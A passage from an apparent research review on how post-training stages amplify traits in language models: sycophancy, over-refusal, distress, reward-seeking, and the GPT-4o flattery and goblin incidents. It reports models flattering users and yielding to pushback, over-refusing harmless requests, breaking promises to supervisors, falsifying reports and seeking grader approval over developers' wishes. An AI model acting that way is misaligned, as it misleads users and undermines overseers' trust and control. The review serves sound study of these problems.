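| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
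| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 went through RLVR after preference optimisation. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation is probably not the main cause of flattery, because every SFT model scored at least 92% as high as its preference-optimised successor. On the social test, nearly all of the increase came at SFT, which supports their conclusion well. On the pushback test, every model ended with a lower score than its base model. But the base models had to answer without a chat template and often produced malformed answers, so their scores are the least reliable in the table.

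The opinion test supports the conclusion less well. Comparing total scores attributes to SFT both the flattery that the base model already had and the 50% that an indifferent model would score. Olmo 3's score rose 21.9 points from the base model to the final model, of which SFT added 8.0, DPO 2.2 and RLVR 11.7.

That last gain is the clearest sign in these comparisons that reinforcement learning can increase flattery. It came from a stage that should not directly reward agreement, and its cause is unknown. The test leaves out answers that don't take a side, so RLVR may have changed which questions Olmo 3 took a side on as well as which side it took. In Tülu 3, RLVR added only 1.5 points.

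Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for the source of flattery. They found a direction in each model's activations that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then measured how strongly training examples activated it. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all SFT datasets.

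Volume is a poor measure of DPO's effect, however, because DPO learns from the difference between two answers. The preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, so the comparisons favoured agreement. The analysis also leaves out RLVR, for which developers release prompts and rewards but no answers. The direction is doubtful for Olmo 3, because adding it to the model's activations raised flattery by less than one point out of 100, compared with 20 points or more in the other two models.

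Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the flattery learned during SFT may also have come from the preference training of the commercial assistants that wrote many of the examples.

### How comparison data change the result

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of DPO in the same Olmo 3 model. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected to the answers in 11 ways. The SFT model gave in 12% of the time and the DPO model 32%. RLVR left the rate about the same.

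DPO therefore multiplied the odds of giving in by about 3.5 on Blank and colleagues' test, but by only 1.15 on Yang and colleagues' pushback test. The type of pressure may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues build up to objections with justifications and citations, while Blank and colleagues sometimes just demand that the model admit a mistake.

The comparison data contain no obvious flattery. Only 11 of about 260,000 comparisons involve a user correcting a fact, and none rewards the model for wrongly giving in. But in half of the comparisons, the preferred answer comes from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, and the larger model gives in to pushback 22.5 times as often. After DPO on that half alone, Olmo 3 gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

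They then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The best predictor of a trained model's flattery was

log(preferred teacher's rate of giving in / rejected teacher's rate of giving in),

which explained 76% of the variation. This follows from the mathematics of DPO. If one teacher writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is the logarithm of how much likelier the first teacher is to write a given answer. Flattery can therefore have a positive reward gap even though no rater ever preferred a flattering answer to a correction.

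Six other methods that learn from contrasts between good and bad answers produced at least as much flattery as DPO. SFT on the preferred answers alone increased flattery less than half as much. Filtering the data didn't remove the problem, because the signal was spread thinly across the whole dataset.

On the same test, flattery fell slightly during DPO in Tülu 3, whose comparison answers came from a wider pool of models. When Blank and colleagues used the two Qwen models to rewrite those answers and repeated DPO, flattery more than doubled. It is therefore hard to predict whether a model's flattery rose or fell just from knowing that it went through DPO. None of these open models learned from its own users' ratings, unlike GPT-4o, which had done so before its flattery became notorious in 2025.

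### Instruction data in base models

A base model may already have learned from assistant-style text. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked flattery through 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, most of them saved during pretraining. They showed the model a short moral account, inserted a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" as if the model had given it, and had the user disagree. They measured how much more likely the model was to abandon the verdict after the disagreement than after a neutral reply.

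In Olmo 3 7B, this probability jumped from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of mid-training, just after the developers introduced data containing instructions. The released base model comes from a later point in training, so comparisons that start from it miss the jump. Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, had no such jump before post-training but rose from 10 to 27 points at SFT. Across 29 lineages, the typical change between base and final model was 11 points, in either direction.

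Huang and Cai found substantial yielding in most base models, whereas Yao and colleagues found little. In Huang and Cai's tests, the models had to keep to a verdict that the researchers had written, often against a stated opinion. The models Yao and colleagues tested had to keep to their own factual answers in the face of simple expressions of doubt, which is probably easier.

The average also doesn't show on which questions a model gives in to the user. In one account, a person puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When the user offered a contrary opinion, the chance that Hermes 3, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, would abandon its verdict rose from 12% to 94%. Other assistants built on the same base model give in on different questions.

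Huang and Cai tried to predict this pattern from earlier checkpoints to measure how much of it each stage explains, after allowing for answers that change without any pressure. For assistants that had been through SFT, predicting responses to a contrary opinion from the base model removed at most 15% of the remaining error, while predicting them from the assistant's own DPO version removed 85 to 98%. For five versions of Olmo 3 trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, predicting from the base model removed 33 to 94% across all types of pressure. Reinforcement learning alone thus preserved more of the base model's particular weaknesses than the usual sequence of stages did.

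### Caution

Caution includes refusing harmful requests, which developers intend, and refusing harmless ones, which they call over-refusal. *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, while their chat versions refused 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests. Post-training nearly doubled intended refusals and left over-refusal unchanged, at least on those requests. Harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as the one about "killing" a Linux process, are a harder test of over-refusal.

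The 48% refusal rate may itself come from assistants, because recent pretraining data contain text written by ChatGPT. In the discussion of *Base LLMs refuse too*, one of its researchers reported that Pythia 12B, whose training data predate ChatGPT, refused 13% of harmful requests. When the prompt began by describing a helpful, polite AI assistant, it refused 100%, though often clumsily. That description changed the refusal rate more than post-training did in the other models.

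Base and chat models also seem to share part of the mechanism for refusing. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that a single direction in the internal activations controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that the same direction controls refusal in the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and a small Qwen model. In those two models, chat training appears to have strengthened an existing mechanism.

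The increase in refusals comes early in post-training. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compared successive OLMo releases and found little refusal in the base model, but near-total refusal of a selected set of prompts from SFT onwards. The test could not have detected a later increase, because the SFT model already refused almost all of these prompts.

Over-refusal can also begin at SFT. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes safety training in Hausa, a West African language. After SFT on one dataset, the model refused 40.5% of harmless requests. Adding DPO cut this to 11%, close to the base model's rate, and the model still refused every harmful request.

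Developers can use preference optimisation to target over-refusal. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) built comparisons that favour a helpful answer to a harmless request over an unnecessary refusal, because instruction tuning had made models both safer and more prone to over-refusal. Training on ordinary users' preferences can also reduce refusal. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on Chatbot Arena votes lowered refusal of harmful requests by 9.1 percentage points in one model and by 6.8 points in another that had seen safety-related text at the end of pretraining.

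The same preference optimisation method can affect models differently. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) tested whether models that read images would decline questions the image couldn't answer. SFT raised the refusal rate to at least 84% in all three models, but with DPO it was 31%, 40% and 89%.

These results suggest that over-refusal doesn't have to come from reinforcement learning. They don't rule out RLHF as a cause, because none of the experiments used a reward model trained on harmlessness. Revel and colleagues found that such training increased the reward for refusal, so RLHF could well have made some commercial assistants over-cautious. Outsiders can't easily check this because companies keep their safety data private. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that refusal varied greatly among released assistants, with Mistral-7B-Instruct complying with about 70% of harmful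 requests, but could not explain the differences without that data.

Hedging also seems to grow mainly at SFT. In Yang and colleagues' social test, advice that avoids direct guidance became much more common at SFT in all three model families. But Yao and colleagues found that finished models gave their chosen multiple-choice answers a typical probability of 89% or more, well above their accuracy. An assistant can therefore become more evasive when giving advice while becoming overconfident about facts.

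### Distress

Some models produce text that reads like despair when a user keeps rejecting their answers. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) measured this by giving models tasks, including number puzzles with no solution, and telling them after each answer that it was wrong. An AI judge scored each response for frustration from 0 to 10, where 5 or more means strong negative emotion. More than 70% of conversations with Gemma 3 27B reached that level over eight turns of an impossible puzzle, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

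A base model can't take part in such a conversation reliably, so the researchers used prefilling, in which a model continues a response that someone else has begun. They took 20 highly frustrated responses from the Gemma assistant, 10 to number puzzles and 10 to text questions. They cut the puzzle responses at two points: after 20 tokens, while the tone was still neutral, and where emotional language first appeared. They cut the text responses only at the second point. Claude paraphrased the openings to remove Gemma's style. The base and assistant versions of Gemma, Qwen 2.5 and Olmo then each wrote 50 continuations of every opening, and the judge scored only the new text.

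The three base models behaved similarly. On number puzzles, none had an average frustration score above 1.5. On text questions that had already turned emotional, strong frustration appeared in 5% of continuations from Qwen's base model, 8% from Gemma's and 14% from Olmo's. Post-training raised frustration in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and Olmo. From neutral openings, strong frustration appeared in 2% of continuations from base Gemma, 6% from the Gemma assistant and none from the Qwen and Olmo assistants.

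This is amplification in one family and suppression in two, but the tripling from 2% to 6% is a rough estimate. It comes from only ten openings, all taken from conversations in which the Gemma assistant later became frustrated, which may have inflated its rate. The test also leaves out the repeated rejection that makes Gemma's outbursts common.

Soligo and colleagues could not tell which part of Gemma's post-training was responsible, because Google hasn't released the intermediate versions or full details of the training. The cause might be SFT examples, preference data or reinforcement learning. Olmo's intermediate versions are public, so researchers could find out which stage made Olmo calmer.

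Preference optimisation can almost eliminate the trait. The researchers paired 280 frustrated responses to number puzzles with calm responses to the same puzzles, then trained the Gemma assistant on the pairs once with DPO. Strongly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3% across all their tests, including on text questions, and maths and reasoning scores did not fall. SFT on 650 calm responses had failed to reduce frustration, and one version slightly increased it. Like Blank and colleagues' results, this suggests that training a model to contrast two answers changes a trait more than training it to imitate one.

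The DPO repair is better at preventing outbursts than at ending them. When the repaired model started partway through an extremely frustrated response, 38% of its continuations were still strongly frustrated, about the same as for the base model. Signs of negative emotion in the model's middle layers also fell after DPO, even while it processed frustrated text, suggesting that the training did more than hide the frustration.

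### Reward-seeking

A model that learns what its grader rewards may begin to pursue the grader's approval even when its users or developers want something else. OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because trying to help and trying to score highly produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards helping. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what models believed about the grader and observed whether the models' behaviour changed accordingly.

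They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership wants single ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

grader gap = rate of double quotes when the grader wants them − rate when leadership wants them.

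If the first copy uses double quotes in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Both parties need an opinion because a model told only the grader's opinion might assume that users share it. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests it failed to show that a model trained to please users favoured them over the grader.

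They then applied it to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run on OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints whenever the grader was one of the two parties. It changed little when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and leadership. The gap clearly grew on simple Python tasks and on a test involving promises, but results were mixed on ordinary programming exercises and on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma.

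A more serious conflict in the documents was between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its work only by using that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the documents say the grader rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

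The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it had seen any documents, so its honesty in the last row depended heavily on the belief that the grader favored honesty.

The researchers found that neither better absorption of the documents by later checkpoints nor several other explanations adequately accounted for the results. The small changes in conflicts without a grader also count against the absorption explanation. Earlier work on the same run also found that the model reasoned openly about graders more often as training went on. But on the researchers' own tests for reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints were similar, reasoning about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts and taking actions aimed at the grader in 39 to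 42%.

The comparison has no base-model rate, because even the earliest checkpoint had already been through some reinforcement learning. It shows that reward-seeking grew during the run, but not whether the run created it. It also doesn't describe the model OpenAI released. A reader of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, which tested related checkpoints, pointed out that the released o3 scored lower than both checkpoints, perhaps because of later safety training.

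A second comparison does have a starting rate. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to make OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b cheat on tests for a higher score. On one coding-style choice, the model's average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. The change was much smaller in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model that Redwood had also trained to cheat.

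Reward-seeking doesn't depend on a rater's particular taste the way flattery can. When the grader rewards exactly what the developers intend, reward-seeking and well-intentioned answers earn the same score, so training doesn't select against the trait. A reward-seeking model scores higher when the grader makes mistakes. Correcting one bias in the reward would therefore remove only one of the trait's advantages.

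## Incidents in deployed systems: flattery, goblins and favourite words

Companies seldom disclose which traits training rewarded in a commercial model. OpenAI did so for two: the flattery that followed an update to GPT-4o, and a habit of mentioning goblins, which lasted through several later models. For other familiar habits, such as the word "delve" and lighthouse keepers called Elias, outside researchers have had to infer what was rewarded from the output of commercial models and the training data of open ones.

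### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On 2 May it published a second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), with details of the training and testing.

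OpenAI uses several reward signals at once in reinforcement learning, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The company tests many small changes separately, then combines them in one model. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier conversations) and the freshness of the data.

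One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average, the primary signal takes 1 point off flattering answers, and the thumbs signal adds 2 points. Flattery then lowers the total reward by 0.4 points if the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, but raises it by 0.2 points if it has 40%. Under the optimal-policy formula at β = 5, a model that starts out flattering in 10% of its answers ends at 1.5% in the first case and 23% in the second.

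OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. The offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as maths, coding and personality, generally looked good, but none of those required for release measured flattery. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about flattery, which the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag. OpenAI released the model because of the users' reactions, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

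The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because they relied on some of the same information. OpenAI says it measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in such tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test of approval, whether through better answers or flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study preferred agreeable replies, so they would probably have favoured the update too.

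OpenAI watched early usage over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April had decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

GPT-4o probably flattered users somewhat before this round of reinforcement learning. A reward signal can only restrain a tendency that already exists, and OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But the company gave no rate of flattery for the base model, the SFT model or the versions before and after the update, so outsiders can't calculate how much the trait grew.

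The claim that the thumbs signal increased flattery rests on OpenAI's judgement and on timing. The signal was new when flattery increased, and feedback of this kind can favour agreement. The claim also fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that flattery grows more when the people who write the prompts rate the answers. However, the other changes arrived in the same update, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said each change "may have played a part". It had also seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Training the same model again without the thumbs signal would separate the signal's effect from that of the other changes. OpenAI reported no such run, and nobody else has the reward weights, ratings or intermediate models needed to do it.

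### How OpenAI traced the goblins

The evidence is better for a much less harmful habit, ChatGPT's tendency to mention goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and OpenAI did not investigate further for some months.

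Goblin mentions increased more with GPT-5.4, so OpenAI looked at which conversations contained them. Most involved "Nerdy", a personality users could choose for ChatGPT. Its system prompt told the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor, and to acknowledge and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. On average, Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

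A request for playful language could bring out goblins in a model with no special training, so this concentration alone doesn't show that the reward was responsible. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the answers containing those words in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

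In the terms used for flattery, OpenAI found a positive reward gap for goblins in 76.2% of its datasets. It did not publish the size of the gap or the number of datasets, but the smallest number that can produce 76.2% is 21, with a positive gap in 16. If each dataset were equally likely to have a positive or negative gap, at least 16 of 21 would be positive about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation even with the fewest possible datasets, provided that they are reasonably independent.

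The audit can't show that the reward favoured the word itself. OpenAI compared different answers the model had written, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote a single answer to change one feature. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the Nerdy reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Training would make goblins more common whether the reward favoured the word or playfulness in general, but in the second case another playful tic could still develop if "goblin" were penalised.

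OpenAI also hasn't said how often the model mentioned goblins before reinforcement learning. A rise of 175% means that earlier ChatGPT models already used the word, and OpenAI says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. The change between products was therefore an amplification, but the figure doesn't show how much of the starting rate came from the base model and how much from earlier rounds of post-training.

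### How the habit spread beyond one personality

Goblins also appeared in answers without the Nerdy prompt, although OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers with it. The company measured goblin and gremlin mentions at successive points in training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training.

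The optimal-policy formula would predict no such change, but a real model uses the same weights for every prompt, and the simplest way to make "goblin" more common in one condition may be to make it more likely everywhere. A proportional rise is also compatible with the heavy concentration in Nerdy responses. If a word starts out 78 times as common with the Nerdy prompt as without it and both rates rise tenfold, it is still 78 times as common.

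Figures for released models look different. *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 the rate of goblin mentions rose by 3,881.4%, or about 40-fold, in the Nerdy personality but fell by 3.2% in the default personality. If those figures are right, users of the default personality saw no more goblins in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2. This result and the earlier one can both be true, because successive products differ in many ways and other changes may have offset the transfer in the default personality.

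In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes nearly the opposite problem at Anthropic, where efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Part of the contrast comes from how OpenAI measured the spread. Mentions of goblins rose proportionally in both conditions, but in absolute terms the habit remained largely confined to Nerdy responses. Character traits are also harder to spread than verbal tics, because a model can use a favourite word almost anywhere, while honesty or good judgement requires different behaviour in different situations. A tic that stays within one context is also less likely to attract an investigation, so the known cases probably overstate how readily tics spread.

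Goblins also spread through the training data. OpenAI reuses some of the answers that models write during reinforcement learning as SFT examples. If the reward makes goblins more common in those answers, a model trained on them will mention goblins more often even before its own reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

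Imitation alone usually leaves a trait steady or lets it fade, as it did in Roe and colleagues' experiments. In OpenAI's loop, the reward could increase how often the trait appears between one round of imitation and the next. The loop also makes it harder to tell whether the trait or reinforcement learning came first. Goblins were in GPT-5.5's SFT examples before its reinforcement learning began, but at least partly because of reinforcement learning in earlier models.

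OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses from the comparison. The contaminated SFT data are a likely reason. The Nerdy reward may also have directly affected GPT-5.5 during training, and OpenAI did not measure the two contributions separately.

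OpenAI employees noticed the problem in Codex at once, and the company added an instruction to the prompt. The instruction, which appears in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids any mention of goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. It suppresses the habit without changing the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that runs Codex without the instruction.

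The goblin investigation is stronger evidence than the GPT-4o accounts because it includes an audit of the reward and a measurement of the trait during training. However, it lacks a comparison run of the same model trained without the Nerdy reward, and outsiders cannot repeat the audit because they do not have the scores or the answers.

### "Delve" and other favourite words

Soon after chatbots became popular, words such as "delve", "intricate" and "realm" became much more common in scientific writing. Tom Juzek and Zina Ward looked for the cause in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024). *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) reports that they found no evidence that the models' architecture, the method of choosing each word or the raw training data was responsible. Their comparison of models was consistent with a role for RLHF but did not establish one.

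A second study, Juzek and Ward's *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), compared the base version of Llama 3.2 3B with the finished assistant. They took 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, and had both versions continue each abstract from its midpoint. The table shows how often some words appeared per million words of output.

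| Word | Base model | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The base model already used all of these words, so their growth counts as amplification, but the exact factors are unreliable. Each version wrote a little over two million words, so a rate of 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences. "Radar" is probably an accident of the sample, which included several abstracts about radar. The overall pattern is more reliable. Of the 814 words that the assistant used significantly more than the base model did, 813 were also more common in the assistant's text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

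Juzek and Ward consider human feedback the most plausible cause of the overused words, partly because nobody has shown that instruction tuning causes them. The comparison can't confirm this, because the finished Llama had been through both SFT and DPO. SFT could plausibly amplify a favourite word, as it amplified favourite metaphors in Fortier and colleagues' experiment.

The researchers then tested whether raters prefer these words. They had Llama write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts and selected 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version that contained many of the words whose use had grown and one that contained few. They excluded versions with 21 notorious words, including "delve", because readers may have learned to dislike them. AI companies often recruit raters in the Global South, so the researchers recruited 400 participants from countries there where English is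 widely used, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. After they removed people who failed attention checks or answered too quickly, 4,039 judgements remained.

Participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time. This is statistically significant in a simple test, but that test treats every judgement as independent, even though each person judged up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. The average is still 52.4%, but their reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so an even split is within the margin of error.

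If the preference is real, strong optimisation could still turn it into a large effect. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1 points. Under the optimal-policy formula, that difference multiplies the odds by only 1.6 at β = 5 but by more than 80 at β = 46, and many developers use pressure well above that. An 80-fold increase would match the one for "nuanced". However, the 0.1 points separate whole abstracts that differ in many words, so the reward for any single word should usually be much smaller.

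"Nuanced" fits the theory badly. Its use grew more than that of any other word, yet in pairs where the word-heavy version contained it, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out and put people off, as "delve" may have done in their earlier experiment. Raters who worked before such words became notorious might have judged differently. Meta has the comparisons it used to train Llama, and counting the words in the winning and losing answers would be more informative than any experiment with new raters.

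*Artificial Epanorthosis* makes the same argument about a sentence pattern, the habit of denying one thing in order to assert another ("It's not a tool, it's a partner"). It names RLHF as probably the decisive source, but acknowledges that this is an inference from the work on single words, since the study compares assistants with people and includes no base models.

*Not X, but When* (2026) studied the Mandarin version of the pattern and included earlier training stages. It tested 12 open model versions with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,061 prompts. These were base and SFT models from five families, plus DPO models from two of them. People used the pattern 0.94 times per 10,000 characters, and commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times. Ten of the 12 open versions used it less than 0.5 times, and none exceeded 1.41. SFT and DPO therefore don't routinely increase use of the pattern.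 The commercial models' higher rates could come from their reinforcement learning, but these models also differ from the open ones in size, age and data, and the comparison includes no base versions of them.

Models from nearly the whole industry share some favourite words. *Antislop* (2025) listed the 120 words that each of 67 models overused most relative to human writing, and "flickered" was on the list for 98.5% of them. This overlap could come from raters with similar tastes or from developers training new models on text from older ones, but not from a reward that only one company used, like the one behind the goblins.

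### Elias, Elara and the lighthouse

Names in AI-written fiction are a good test of where a habit comes from, because they are easy to count and some are very rare in human writing. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, using five simple requests such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "Elias" in 26.5%, "Mara" in 16.7% and "Elara" in 13.1%.

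The lighthouse appeared in stories by all four models, but the names varied between models. Google's model used "Elias" about 10,750 times per million words, and Anthropic's used it about 9 times. OpenAI's model used "Mara" almost as often as Google's used "Elias", but Google's hardly used "Mara".

Olmo 3 is the only model in the group with public training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could trace the words from pretraining to output. The table gives occurrences per million words.

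| Text | Elara | Elias | Lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels published 2007–2021 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in the pretraining data | 1.2 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in the post-training data | 108 | 52.7 | 10.1 |
| Stories by the finished Olmo 3 7B Think | 6,626 | 893 | 1,959 |

All three words were therefore present before reinforcement learning, and the two names were much more common in the post-training stories than in the pretraining data. But imitating the average post-training story would not produce the final rates, because "Elara" is about 60 times as common in the model's stories as in the post-training stories, and "lighthouse" is nearly 200 times as common.

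The 11 words appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for SFT, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that small datasets had a disproportionate influence through powerful alignment algorithms. They speculate, but did not test, that training steers the model away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the post-training stories, leaving harmless characters such as lighthouse keepers. For DPO they counted only the preferred answers, so it isn't clear whether the comparisons favoured the 11 words. The SFT data also contained more than twice as many stories with these words as the data for the other two stages combined.

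A simpler explanation may account for part of the gap between the examples and the output. About three-quarters of the post-training stories come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and many are fan fiction, whose characters already have names. The request "Write a story" leaves the model to choose the names. Among training stories whose requests also left the names open, "Elara" may be far more common than its overall rate suggests. Olmo 3's intermediate versions are public, so researchers could also give the same five requests to the SFT, DPO and final models to see at which stage the lighthouses appear.

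Other attempts to trace particular names have led to much earlier text. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) reviews several of them. One traces "Dr. Thorne" to a collection of science-fiction book descriptions in which the name appears 204 times, and another traces the surname in "Elara Voss", a name OpenAI's models often use, to a character in *World of Warcraft*. Such origins might explain how a model learned a name, but not why it produces the name so often.

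Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories with 20 models in four languages. They measured the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name, which averaged about 7%. When they told each model not to use its 20 most frequent names, the chance fell below 2%, but new favourites emerged. Google's Gemma began using "Hemlock". Llama 3.3 70B, which had seldom named its characters before, used "Zorvath" 78 times and "Zephyrine" 73 times. The ban also cut the share of characters in the English stories with a first name found in US records from 52% to 20%.

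A reward for "Elara" would not explain why "Hemlock" becomes common when the usual names are unavailable. The pattern looks more like a general narrowing, in which the model strongly favours whichever available name is most likely. Sharpening or drift during reinforcement learning could produce that, and so could SFT on stories by other assistants. Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested finished models, so their results can't separate these causes. They found that the models can still produce plenty of other names. When they had each model propose five sets of names for a story and chose among them using a running count of the names already used, the chance of a match fell to 0.4%, with no further training.

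## Measuring a trait's growth before release

GPT-4o's flattery and ChatGPT's mentions of goblins reached users before OpenAI had properly investigated either. To detect a trait's growth, a developer can test the model before reinforcement learning starts, at checkpoints during the run, and after training but before release. Early warnings are easier to act on because the developer can still change the reward, but later tests measure something closer to the model that people will use.

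### Forecasting from the starting model

A forecast needs the model that is about to enter reinforcement learning, the reward model and a set of prompts. The developer samples answers to each prompt, marks the ones that show the trait, and scores them all with the reward model. Under the optimal-policy formula, each answer then counts in proportion to exp(β × reward), which gives

forecast rate = total weight of answers with the trait / total weight of all answers.

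A developer can calculate this form of the covariance rule from a sample. Suppose 100 answers to one prompt receive these scores.

| Type of answer | Number | Reward | Weight of each at β = 1 | Weight of each at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 6 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 148 |
| Flattering | 4 | 2.0 | 7.4 | 22,026 |
| Plain | 45 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 12 |
| Plain | 45 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1,808 |

Flattering answers average 1.4 points and plain ones 1.0, a reward gap of 0.4 points, so flattery should rise from its starting rate of 10%. At β = 1, flattering answers have 46 of the total weight of 322, which gives a forecast of 14%. At β = 5, the forecast is 52%. Under best-of-N selection with the same scores, the forecast is 18% at N = 4 and 48% at N = 16.

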